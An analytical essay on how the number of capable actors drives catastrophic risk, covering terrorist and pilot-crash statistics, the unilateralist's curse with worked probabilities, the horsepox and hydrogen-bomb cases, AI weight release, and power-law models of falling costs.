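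Aum's goals are disputed. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) cites interviews that the scholar Mark Juergensmeyer conducted with members of the cult after the attack. He concluded that they expected others to start a nuclear war, and that they hoped to survive it and hold power in Japan afterwards. If so, Aum may not belong in the apocalyptic residual, even though it is the best-known example. RISE, a Chicago group of the 1970s that killed nobody, is a clearer case. Its members wanted to destroy humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few environmentally conscious revolutionaries, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*.

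Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity. Groups currently have a much better chance of success than individuals, but groups with that aim are much rarer, because the members have to share it and few ideologies support it. Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the risk of terrorists destroying humanity to be extremely low in the near to medium term.

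Dangerous people may also prefer weapons they know. FJehn notes that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in 2025 followed an ideology opposed to human birth, whose adherents seem to have used only conventional weapons so far. The two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 did try a less familiar weapon, planting propane bombs in a cafeteria where, Torres notes, 488 students could have died. The bombs failed, and the attackers shot and killed 13 people.

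### Insiders with the means

Aum and RISE had to acquire the means of mass killing, but some people have access to dangerous means through their work. The anthrax letters sent in the United States in autumn 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them on his own. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't settle where the anthrax came from.

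If the FBI was right, a trusted expert with years of access to anthrax was willing to kill with it. But he probably wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible. Some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, and investigators thought he wanted to revive support for his work on a vaccine. The case is much stronger evidence that screening can miss a dangerous insider than that such an insider would want to kill millions.

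Airline pilots are a better test of willingness, because there are many of them and they have the means to kill every time they fly. Employers select them carefully, and doctors examine them regularly. In Intersec's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2023), transport security researchers Brian Michael Jenkins and Bruce Butterworth counted six airliners that pilots had deliberately crashed in 40 years and more than a billion flights, killing 572 people. The count leaves out a China Eastern crash that killed 132 people in 2022, because investigators hadn't yet published a finding. In four of the six crashes, the pilot is known or suspected to have waited until the other pilot left the cockpit.

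Jenkins and Butterworth don't say how many pilots there were, so a rate per pilot requires a guess. If airlines employed 200,000 on average, the six crashes happened over eight million pilot-years, or 0.75 per million pilots per year. The rate would be 1.5 per million with half as many pilots and about 0.4 with twice as many. At the middle rate, about 22 pilots in a million would deliberately crash an airliner during a 30-year career.

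That rate is well above Bostrom's one in a million, even though pilots are selected for reliability. But the two figures aren't equivalent, because a pilot who wants to die and disregards a hundred passengers may have no wish to kill a million strangers. The count is also uncertain, since governments and pilots' associations often dispute findings of pilot suicide.

Among airline pilots, thoughts of suicide are far more common than murder-suicide. Insurance Journal (2022) reported surveys in which about 4% to 8% of airline pilots had contemplated suicide, roughly the same as the general population. Among 200,000 pilots, that would be 8,000 to 16,000 people, compared with six murder-suicide crashes in 40 years.

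The dangerous few are also hard to identify beforehand. The Flight Safety Foundation's *No Clear Pattern* describes research that found 65 suicides and 13 murder-suicides by pilots in the 60 years to April 2015, but no pattern of motives that would help identify the perpetrators. The Foundation also describes a study of 17 events that at least one party to the investigation blamed on a pilot's deliberate act, only four of which involved acute psychosis.

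Outsiders who attack airliners do much less harm per attempt than pilots who crash them deliberately. Jenkins and Butterworth counted 91 attempts to hijack, bomb or otherwise attack an airliner since the attacks of 11 September 2001. These killed 427 passengers and crew, nearly all of them in three attacks. That is about five deaths per attempt, compared with 95 per deliberate crash by a pilot. Fifteen of the attempts were on airlines from economically more advanced countries, and they caused no deaths. Many of the outsiders presumably wanted to kill, but unlike a pilot, they did not already control the aircraft.

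### Why success has to be cheap

As the airline figures show, p depends on both how often people make attempts and how often those attempts succeed. People who badly want mass death might make most of the attempts without accounting for most of the total rate.

Suppose ten governments each have a one in a thousand chance of trying to cause a catastrophe in a given year, and half of their attempts would succeed. They add 10 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.005 catastrophes a year to the total rate. Suppose also that a thousand individuals want mass death and each has a one in ten chance of trying, so they make an average of 100 attempts a year. Their share of the total depends on how often they succeed.

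| Chance that an individual's attempt succeeds | Individuals' contribution to the total rate | Individuals' share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 2% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.005 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 99.5% |

These figures are invented too, but they show how individuals can make almost all of the attempts and still account for little of the risk. If an attempt requires six steps and an individual has a one in ten chance of completing each, the whole attempt succeeds one time in a million. Tripling the chance at every step raises this to about one in 1,400, and the individuals' share of the total risk goes from 2% to 94%. A tool that modestly improves individuals' chances at every step could therefore make them, rather than governments, the source of most of the risk.

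In 2020 Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps that an attacker must complete. As FJehn describes the model, weaker malicious actors are more numerous, but the few powerful ones are more likely to complete every step, so most of the current risk from malice comes from people inside well-resourced institutions. Sandberg and Nelson say this could change if the steps become much easier.

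While causing a catastrophe remains expensive, the few dangerous actors are more likely to be people who already control a powerful organisation. FJehn cites a 2020 report by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, who point to dictators such as Hitler and Stalin as people who had malevolent traits and controlled a state. Sotos notes that Stalin's state killed a million people in 1937 and 1938, and that Stalin couldn't have done this if he had lived in Switzerland.

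Even if a catastrophe is easy to cause, the few dangerous actors make up most of the total risk only if everyone else is very safe. In the example with a million actors, ordinary people each had a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. If carelessness or bad judgement raised that to one in a million, they would together contribute about 1 to the total rate, and the 100 dangerous actors' share would fall from 99% to 9%.

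Torres suspects that mistakes could be the greater danger, because far more people might cause a disaster by accident than on purpose. In one of Torres's examples, 500 people each have a 1% chance of accidentally pressing a "doomsday button" in a decade. The chance that at least one of them presses it in that time is 99%.

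## How well-meaning actors cause harm: the unilateralist's curse

Many mistaken actors judge an act before doing it, unlike someone who presses a doomsday button by accident. If several people could each do the same act alone, the one who does it is likely to be whoever overrated it most. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

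"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes a hypothetical case in which any of twenty advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the global average temperature falls by almost one degree. None of the nations is selfish or careless, and they disagree only about whether the act is worthwhile.

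### The model step by step

Suppose N agents are each considering the same act. Its true value, V*, is what it would add to the common good, so V* is negative if the act would do more harm than good. Each agent's estimate equals V* plus a random error, and the errors are independent. An agent acts if their estimate is above zero.

If the act is harmful, an agent acts only when their error is large enough to outweigh the harm. With V* at −1, for instance, the error must be larger than 1. Let F(x) be the chance that an error is no larger than x. One agent then refrains with probability F(−V*), and all N refrain with probability F(−V*)^N, by the same multiplication that gave the chance of a year without a catastrophe. The chance that at least one agent acts wrongly is

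1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and his co-authors assume that errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so agents are as likely to underrate the act as to overrate it. If the act's true value, V*, is −1, the harm is about as large as a typical error, and F(1), the probability that an agent's error is below 1, is 0.841.

| Agents able to act (N) | Chance that at least one does the harmful act |
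|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The chance first passes 50% with five agents. The paper gives four, but the exact figure for four is 49.9%.

Agents can also wrongly refrain from a good act, but a group is less likely to make this mistake as N grows. If V* is +1, a single agent would refrain 16% of the time, while five agents would all refrain only about 0.01% of the time. Because one agent is enough to act, a large group will almost always take a good opportunity, but also a bad one.

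As the number of agents (N) rises, the chance that at least one of them takes a harmful action approaches certainty. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier draft by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), gives a short proof of this, with one exception. If the agents' errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds that limit, no agent can misjudge the action badly enough to take it, so the chance stays at zero however many agents there are.

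### Judgement against numbers

The worse the act, the more agents it takes before one of them is likely to do it. The table gives the number of agents at which the chance that at least one acts reaches one half.

| True value (V*) | Chance that one agent acts (bell curve) | Agents needed for an even chance (bell curve) | Agents needed if large errors are more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 4 | 5 |
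| −2 | 2.3% | 30 | 23 |
| −3 | 0.13% | 513 | 96 |
| −4 | 0.003% | 21,900 | 400 |

For a given number of agents, the risk depends only on the size of the harm relative to the size of their errors, so halving everyone's errors has the same effect as doubling the harm. If there is an even chance that at least one of four agents goes wrong, halving their errors allows 30 agents at the same risk, and cutting the errors to a quarter allows 21,900. On these assumptions, a modest improvement in judgement can offset a much larger increase in the number of agents. Averaging four independent estimates halves the error.

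However, this depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. The last column uses a Laplace distribution, which has the same standard deviation but produces very large errors more often. Cutting errors to a quarter then allows only 400 agents instead of 21,900. The lower figure may be the better guide for real decisions because people sometimes overlook a decisive fact, but nobody has measured how errors about catastrophic acts are distributed.

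More agents also make it more likely that someone will carry out a worse act. The expected loss is the size of the harm multiplied by the chance that somebody carries out the act. With five agents, this loss is greatest when V* is about −1, because hardly anyone would mistake a much worse act for a good one. With a thousand agents, it is greatest when V* is about −2.7.

### Auctions, juries and vetoes

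The unilateralist's curse is named after the *winner's curse* in auction theory. When bidders estimate the value of the same item, such as the oil under a piece of land, the highest bidder wins. If the average estimate is about right, the winner has probably paid too much. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of five estimates is on average 1.2 standard deviations too high, and the highest of a hundred is 2.5 too high. In the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic person also decides the outcome, though they are trying to help everyone rather than make a profit.

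Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, gives the opposite result for majority votes. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Suppose 21 agents are considering a harmful act with V* at −1. If any one of them can act alone, the chance that someone does is 97%. If they act only on a majority vote, the chance is about one in 8,000, even though they have the same information.

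The curse also works in reverse when any one agent can block a good act. If V* is +1 and all five agents must agree, there is a 58% chance that at least one wrongly refuses. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Vetoes often reflect national interest, so only some of them are examples of the curse. The reverse case matters for catastrophic risk because a treaty that every state must ratify can fail if a single state underrates it. Similarly, if everyone had a veto over dangerous acts, one pessimist could block a useful vaccine.

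### Sharing information and allowing for one's own optimism

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who could act alone for the common good, or alone block others from acting, should become less likely to do so, until the group would act as often as it should if everyone followed the principle.

The most direct way to counter the unilateralist's curse is to share information before anyone decides. If five agents average their estimates, the chance that they go ahead with an act whose true value, V*, is −1 falls from 58% to 1.3%. But the agents may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree after a full discussion. Sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous act, as when scientists are deciding whether to reveal a hazardous discovery.

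Agents who can't talk to each other can still correct for the curse. A sensible bidder at an auction estimates what the item is worth assuming their bid is the highest, and bids less as a result. Similarly, an agent can estimate how good the act is assuming everyone else has decided against it.

Suppose there are two agents, and the true values of acts like this one vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, as do the errors in the agents' estimates. An agent whose estimate is 0.54 should expect a true value of 0.27, because on average half of the estimate is error. If the other agent has refrained, their estimate was probably lower, which reduces the expected value to zero. The agent should therefore act only on an estimate above 0.54. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. The 2013 draft and the published paper both give these thresholds.

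If four agents each act only when they estimate an act's value to be above 1, at least one of them will do a harmful act with a true value (V*) of −1 about 9% of the time, compared with 50% if they act on any positive estimate. They will also all pass up a good act with a V* of +1 about 6% of the time, which would almost never happen with the lower threshold.

The agents don't need anyone to enforce this caution. In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) considered identical agents who want the same outcome and can't communicate. He proved that the best strategy they could all follow is also a Nash equilibrium, so no agent could improve the outcome by departing from it alone.

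*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on an online forum, goes further and argues that the curse applies only to agents who aren't fully rational. An agent's choice to publish a risky paper matters only if everyone else stays silent, so a rational agent decides on that assumption. Everyone else's silence suggests that they think the paper harmful, which is a reason to stay silent too. But if all of them stay silent for this reason, their silence is no evidence of what they think, and each has reason to trust their own view again. Agents who favour publication can resolve this by publishing only some of the time.

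In the post's example, 15 agents each have a 75% chance of judging a paper correctly, and harmful and useful papers are equally likely. By the post's equations, an agent who favours publication should publish with a probability of about 15%. The table compares this rule with other ways of deciding.

| How the 15 agents decide | A harmful paper appears | A useful paper doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|
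| Each follows their own judgement | 99% | almost never |
| Each publishes with the best probability | 43% | 18% |
| One agent decides for everyone | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Rational agents avoid near-certain failure, as the post claims, but they are still wrong about 30% of the time overall, which is slightly worse than letting any one of them decide alone. The post recommends a majority vote. Bostrom and his co-authors acknowledge that fully rational agents could manage the curse, but doubt that people can do the calculation.

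### Deferring to a vote, a rule or one member

People who disagree about whether to act can still agree on who decides. Bostrom and his co-authors call this "comply in action, defy in thought", since the agents may keep their own opinions. Even an arbitrary rule reduces the risk. If only the tallest agent may act and V* is −1, the chance of the harmful act falls to 16%, however many agents there are. Few people would accept such a rule, so the paper's proposals are to defer to existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go and abide by the result.

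Scientists have sometimes made decisions about risky research collectively. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. In 2003, a group of journals agreed to watch for papers that were especially open to misuse and to take outside advice on them.

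Deferring to national law doesn't help when the danger crosses borders, because the most permissive country then decides for everyone. Voting raises the question of who should vote. A vote limited to those able to act favours enthusiasts, because it leaves out people who never acquired the means only because they decided long ago that the act was a bad idea. A country that intends to go ahead whatever the result also has a doubtful claim to a vote.

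### Whether people allow for the curse

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Some were games for members of the public, and others gave realistic scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. The people who could force an outcome on the group shared a goal but had different information. They usually acted too often, because they went ahead when an act looked only slightly better than the alternative and didn't allow enough for what others might know. Some also held back from acts that looked good, because they didn't want sole responsibility if things went wrong. This reluctance reduced the excess action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

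Baldava's *Unilateralist* rebuilds one of the games as a computer simulation. A group must open one of two boxes, and only one contains a reward. The group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B. Each member gets a private clue with a stated chance of being right, from 51% to 100%, and decides how reliable a clue must be before they insist on box B.

In Baldava's approximation of the experimental results, people's average threshold for insisting on B is about 76% in a group of three and 77% in a group of 50, while the best threshold rises from about 75% to 97%. People are therefore about right in the small group and far too willing to insist in the large one. If everyone used a 76% threshold, then in cases where A held the reward, at least one person would wrongly insist on B 17% of the time in a group of three and 95% of the time in a group of 50. These figures come from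 a student's simplified model and are only a rough guide to what the participants did.

The evidence suggests that people don't adjust much for the number of others who could act. That is worrying for technologies with thousands of users, because the aversion to sole responsibility seems to protect only small groups. A laboratory game can't show how much more careful people would be if millions of lives were at stake.

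### Rabbits, the hydrogen bomb and horsepox

The clearest historical example of a harmful act that Bostrom and his co-authors give is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them in, and in 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin underestimated the damage, as the model predicts, but he also wanted to hunt, so he wasn't acting purely for the common good.

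In 1979, the American magazine *The Progressive* published an account of how the hydrogen bomb works. Its staff believed that secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. They accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the bomb, but thought the benefit was greater. According to Bostrom and his co-authors, only four governments were thought to know the secret, and each had decided to keep it. Those governments had their own interests in secrecy, so their silence is weak evidence of what was best for the world. The paper leaves open whether publication was a mistake.

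The published version adds the case of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that a nuclear explosion was possible. He decided to tell nobody, but changed his mind when war broke out because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. He told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Other physicists were making the same discovery, so keeping the secret would have required all of them to stay silent.

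The most discussed biological case is the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, which killed about a billion people before its eradication in 1980. David Evans, a Canadian virologist, and his colleagues made horsepox in the laboratory with funding from the company Tonix. Horsepox doesn't cause disease in people, but critics feared that publishing the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox. In *Horsepox synthesis* (2018), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Gregory Lewis asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist in a hundred pursues work that the others would leave alone. If each of a hundred scientists independently has a 1% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

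The decision to publish may have followed the same pattern. Evans described the experiment at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016, and two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2018). The two rejections may have had nothing to do with safety. But if each journal had, say, a one-in-three chance of accepting a paper, an author who tried three journals would get it published about 70% of the time.

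Sharing information might have prevented the synthesis. Tonix's chief executive, Seth Lederman, told NPR that he wouldn't have been interested in making the virus if he had known that a natural sample was available for vaccine research. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had one, according to the same report (KPBS, 2018).

It is still unclear whether the work did more harm than good. Nautilus' *The Case for More Pox Research* argued that horsepox could become the basis of a better smallpox vaccine with fewer side effects. If that is right, V* may have been positive, in which case the scientists who would have refrained were wrong. No misuse of the work has come to light, but this proves little, because the feared misuse was a rare event that might be decades away.

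### Releasing the weights of AI models

Some developers keep an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, private and let people use the model only through their own service, while others publish the weights for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that published weights have "no undo button", because people can copy them indefinitely, and that users can remove a model's safeguards cheaply. If a model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, a single developer can make it available to everyone by publishing its weights.

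*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that developers should decide whether to release model weights by carefully weighing costs and benefits, not from a belief that weights should always be public. It says that releasing a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible. This is sensible advice for a single developer, but the curse would remain even if every developer followed it. If five developers with comparable models each made an honest calculation, the one that erred most in favour of release would decide for the rest. *Beyond the Binary* finds that developers also have different aims. One seems mainly interested in cost and performance, another is trying to build artificial general intelligence, and a third wants to make the most advanced models available to all. Commercial and ideological motives could push a developer towards release even without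 an error of judgement.

A release is usually judged by its *marginal risk*, meaning how much it changes the danger compared with what is already available. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement on this approach. Marginal risk is the right measure of a single release, but using it lets the most optimistic developer set the standard for everyone else. Once that developer has published a dangerous model, a similar model from a second developer adds little risk, so the second developer can reasonably publish too.

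*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on practical biological knowledge relevant to misuse before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. OpenAI's researchers still concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b could add new capabilities for biological misuse.

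Withholding a model also achieves less if others are likely to publish. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long people take to find a substitute for a withheld model. A rival's release is one of several routes to a substitute, and the rates of independent routes add together. If five rivals would each publish independently after an average of five years, the first release would come after about one year on average.

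Commey's baseline assumes that skilled attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average, and defenders after 1.43 years. After a year, 61% of the skilled attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute, so publishing then would give new access to a larger share of defenders than of skilled attackers. But casual attackers, who have few other ways to get the capability, would gain almost all of it. Publishing would therefore add few skilled actors to N and possibly many unskilled ones. Commey finds that each of four release policies, from full control to almost unrestricted release, is best under some assumptions.

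### Whether unilateral action is mostly good

Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that the principle of conformity would have improved history. Much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and they concede in the 2013 draft that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. Both versions discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was by leaking the Pentagon Papers. Most officials with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so following an imagined vote among those officials would have kept the papers secret.

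"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" replies that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. Past societies may also have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. The 2013 draft adds that the many successes might amount to a single lucky bet on science and innovation, which is hard to test because nobody can rerun history. For Ellsberg, the paper suggests including the public in the imagined vote, since they might well have favoured the leak.

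*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, concludes that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. It lists people whose unilateral acts did great good, including Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. It argues that caution should rest on evidence of specific harms, and that well-meaning people are at most a minor factor when it comes to weapons.

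Some of the examples don't fit the model, which assumes that everyone involved is trying to serve the common good. The slaveholders who opposed Tubman were not, and commenters on the post made a similar point about Galileo and Ellsberg. Petrov's case is closer to a veto, since he declined to pass on a warning that might have led others to launch missiles. His case shows the value of requiring several people to agree before a catastrophic act, which also guards against the curse.

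The stronger objection is that most unilateral acts can't do much harm. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions already control many of its effects. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Entrepreneurs should pursue ideas that most people think worthless, since most failures are cheap and a few successes are valuable.

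Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare extreme harms, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He mentions research that gives flu viruses new abilities, which researchers defended by citing safety reviews designed for ordinary science. Such acts may be rare, but they are the ones that could cause a catastrophe, so the average result of past dissent is a poor guide to their risk. A thousand harmless successes wouldn't compensate for one disaster that killed ten million people.

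### How mistaken judgement adds to malice

Better information makes mistaken actors less dangerous, but it can help malicious ones. Votes and rules restrain only people willing to obey them, and screening for malice misses well-meaning people who could cause harm by mistake.

The risks from mistakes and from malice can be added once both are expressed as expected catastrophes per year. The model gives the chance that someone does a harmful act, and most harmful acts don't kill ten million people, so that chance has to be multiplied by the chance that the act causes a catastrophe. Suppose that 100 laboratories could each run an experiment with a one in a hundred chance of causing one. Each has a 2.3% chance a year of wrongly deciding to run it, which is the figure for V* at −2. Together they add 100 × 0.023 × 0.01, or 0.023, expected catastrophes a year. If malicious staff add another 0.002,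 the total is 0.025. Halving the size of the laboratories' errors in judgment would cut their part to about 0.00003 on the bell curve, and almost all the remaining risk would come from malice.

A mistaken act can also increase the risk from malice. A well-meaning researcher might publish something that raises the number of actors able to cause a catastrophe from 1,000 to 10,000. If each has a one in a million chance of causing one in a given year, the total rate rises from 0.001 to 0.01 per year. It stays there unless someone develops a defence, even if the researcher never makes another mistake.

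## How falling cost enlarges the set of capable actors

One publication can multiply the number of capable actors almost overnight. Falling costs can do the same more slowly, without anyone deciding that it should happen. As equipment gets cheaper and software takes over work that used to need specialists, people who could never have afforded to cause a catastrophe become able to do so.

In a simple model, each actor has some amount of resources, including money, equipment, staff and expertise, and the cost of a catastrophe is the amount needed to cause it. The number of capable actors, N, is the number whose resources exceed that cost. How fast N grows as the cost falls depends on how many actors have resources just below it.

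Large fortunes roughly follow a power law, in which the number of people with at least R in resources is proportional to R^(−a). The larger a is, the faster that number falls as R rises. If the cost of causing a catastrophe falls to a tenth, the number of people who can afford it rises by a factor of 10^a, which is 10 when a is 1 and about 32 when a is 1.5.

*The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, a draft paper by Shovelain and Turchin (2018), uses a Pareto exponent of 1.59 for wealth in the United States. At that value, halving the price of something triples the number of people who can buy it. Sotos's counts of billionaires imply somewhat lower exponents, about 1.4 for fortunes between $10 billion and $50 billion and about 1.1 for those between $1 billion and $10 billion.

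The table starts with ten capable actors and lowers the cost.

| Cost compared with the start | Capable actors if a = 1 | Capable actors if a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10 | 10 |
| One tenth | 100 | 316 |
| One hundredth | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| One thousandth | 10,000 | 316,000 |

This growth can't go on forever, because N can't exceed the number of people alive, and a power law fits the rich much better than it fits everyone else.

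The cost in the model is the cost of the whole undertaking, so a large fall in the price of one input may change little. Suppose a is 1.5 and one input makes up a tenth of the cost. If that input becomes free, N rises by only 17%. If it makes up nine tenths of the cost, N rises 32-fold. Some inputs, such as the help of an expert who refuses to take part, can't be bought at any price, and cheaper equipment makes no difference to an actor who lacks one of them.

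### Why the newcomers differ from the old holders

After a tenfold fall in cost, 90% of the capable actors are newcomers if a is 1, and 97% if a is 1.5. The average p then depends mostly on the newcomers' p, so the past behaviour of the old holders is a poor guide to it.

So far, nearly all of those able to kill millions have been governments. Rivals can threaten a government, and governments choose and supervise the people who handle their weapons. Someone who buys a cheap technology may go through no screening, and may have nothing that others could threaten. But most private citizens have no war to win and no rival to strike first, so the typical newcomer could easily be safer than the typical government with such weapons.

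The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in the sceptical blog post *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk*, expects the number of people with access to grow by a factor of thousands or millions as technology spreads, until they include someone misanthropic enough to attempt a worldwide catastrophe. If one person in a million is like this, as Bostrom guesses, increasing the number of randomly chosen actors from ten to 316,000 would raise the chance of including at least one from 0.001% to 27%.

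Falling cost can also change the behaviour of people who were already capable. *The main goal of my work*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that would-be attackers will need less motivation, as well as less knowledge, talent and resources. Few people stay committed to a project that takes ten years and a fortune, but one that takes a month might attract someone in a passing rage. The post acknowledges that the deadliest biological attack by a small group killed only five people, and bases its argument that the future could be worse on this change in who would try.

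It helps to count actors and attempts separately. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post on nine cyberattack scenarios, breaks the frequency of attacks into the number of actors and the attempts each one makes, then estimates the chance of success step by step. If a cheaper technology brought ten times as many actors, each of whom tried twice as often and was three times as likely to succeed, the rate of successful attacks would rise 60-fold, rather than the tenfold we would expect from the number of actors alone.

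### Growth that compounds

Shovelain and Turchin objected that Sotos had kept the number of capable actors, N, constant, although a technical civilisation keeps improving its technology. In their forecast, N grows exponentially if the price of a dangerous technology falls by the same percentage every year and wealth follows a power law. If the power-law exponent a is 1.59 and the price halves every two years, N triples every two years.

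The chance of survival is about e raised to minus the accumulated total rate. When N grows exponentially, the accumulated rate does too, so the chance of survival is an exponential of an exponential. Shovelain and Turchin describe the growth of risk as "at least double exponential". This is slightly misleading for the early years, when the chance of a catastrophe is small and grows only about as fast as N. The chance of survival falls sharply later, once the accumulated rate gets close to 1.

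In their main illustration, each actor has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and the chance that one has happened climbs from about 1% to 99% in ten years as the number of capable actors grows. They call such a period a "dangerous decade" and thought one might begin as early as the 2020s, though the dates in their table are only examples.

Two errors make the risk rise too fast in this illustration. Shovelain and Turchin meant the number of actors to double every two years, but their formula doubles it every 1.4 years. They also multiplied the current number of actors by the number of years elapsed, as if there had always been that many. The next table corrects both errors, starting from the roughly 150 actors their formula implies at the beginning of the decade.

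| Years from the start | Chance of a catastrophe by then, in the draft | Chance if actors double every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 14% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 37% | 3% |
| 8 | 76% | 6% |
| 10 | 99% | 12% |
| 16 | almost 100% | 66% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 99% |

With the corrections, the chance passes one half after about 15 years instead of seven. If N triples every two years, as the paper's own figure for wealth implies, it passes one half after about ten. The main point still holds. Risk that builds up this way looks negligible for years and then becomes overwhelming within a few doublings.

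In a further version, p also rises because the technology becomes more powerful. The total rate then grows faster than exponentially, and catastrophe becomes nearly certain in under three years. This version can't hold for long because the formula eventually pushes p above 1, as noted in the draft.

Shovelain and Turchin also describe how a smaller disaster might limit this risk by halting technological progress before a larger one became possible. But if the number of actors grew very quickly, many smaller disasters could happen at about the same time and do as much damage as a large one.

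The weakest part of the forecast is its speed. Shovelain and Turchin assume that biotechnology and AI advance about as fast as computer chips, and they cite the price of reading DNA, which has fallen even faster. Reading DNA is only one input among many, so its price may be a very poor guide to the cost of causing a catastrophe.

### Few steps or many

In the threshold model, capability is all or nothing, and anyone who can pay the cost succeeds. Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) instead uses a risk chain, in which every actor has some chance of success and more powerful actors have a better chance. They assume that power follows a power law, with many weak actors and a handful of strong ones. The chance of passing a step in the chain rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for the weakest actors to near certainty for the strongest.

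A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two assumptions interact. Suppose there are 100,000 individuals, 10,000 small groups, 1,000 large organisations and 100 governments, and that each kind of actor has ten times the power of the kind before it. An individual has a 1% chance of passing any one step, a small group 9%, a large organisation 50% and a government 91%. Each actor makes one attempt.

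| Steps in the chain | Expected successes | Share from individuals and small groups | Share from large organisations | Share from governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,490 | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| 2 | 425 | 22% | 59% | 19% |
| 3 | 208 | 4% | 60% | 36% |
| 5 | 93 | under 0.1% | 33% | 66% |
| 10 | 40 | almost none | 2% | 98% |

Individuals are ten times as numerous as small groups, but a small group is about nine times as likely to pass a step. With one step, these advantages nearly cancel. Each further step multiplies the small group's advantage by nine, while the ratio of individuals to groups stays the same. If a weak actor's chance of passing each step is proportional to its power, the weakest actors dominate only when the number of steps is smaller than the exponent a.

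In Sandberg and Nelson's model too, a powerful actor is the more likely culprit until only a few steps are needed. Weaker actors can then quickly become more likely. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one most limits what actors can achieve.

This result concerns who is to blame if something happens, not how likely it is to happen. In the example, cutting the chain from five steps to one raises the expected number of successes 27-fold and shifts most of them from governments to individuals and small groups. The example assumes that everyone is equally willing to try. If individuals and small groups tried a thousand times as often as the others, their share of the successes in a five-step chain would rise from under 0.1% to 40%.

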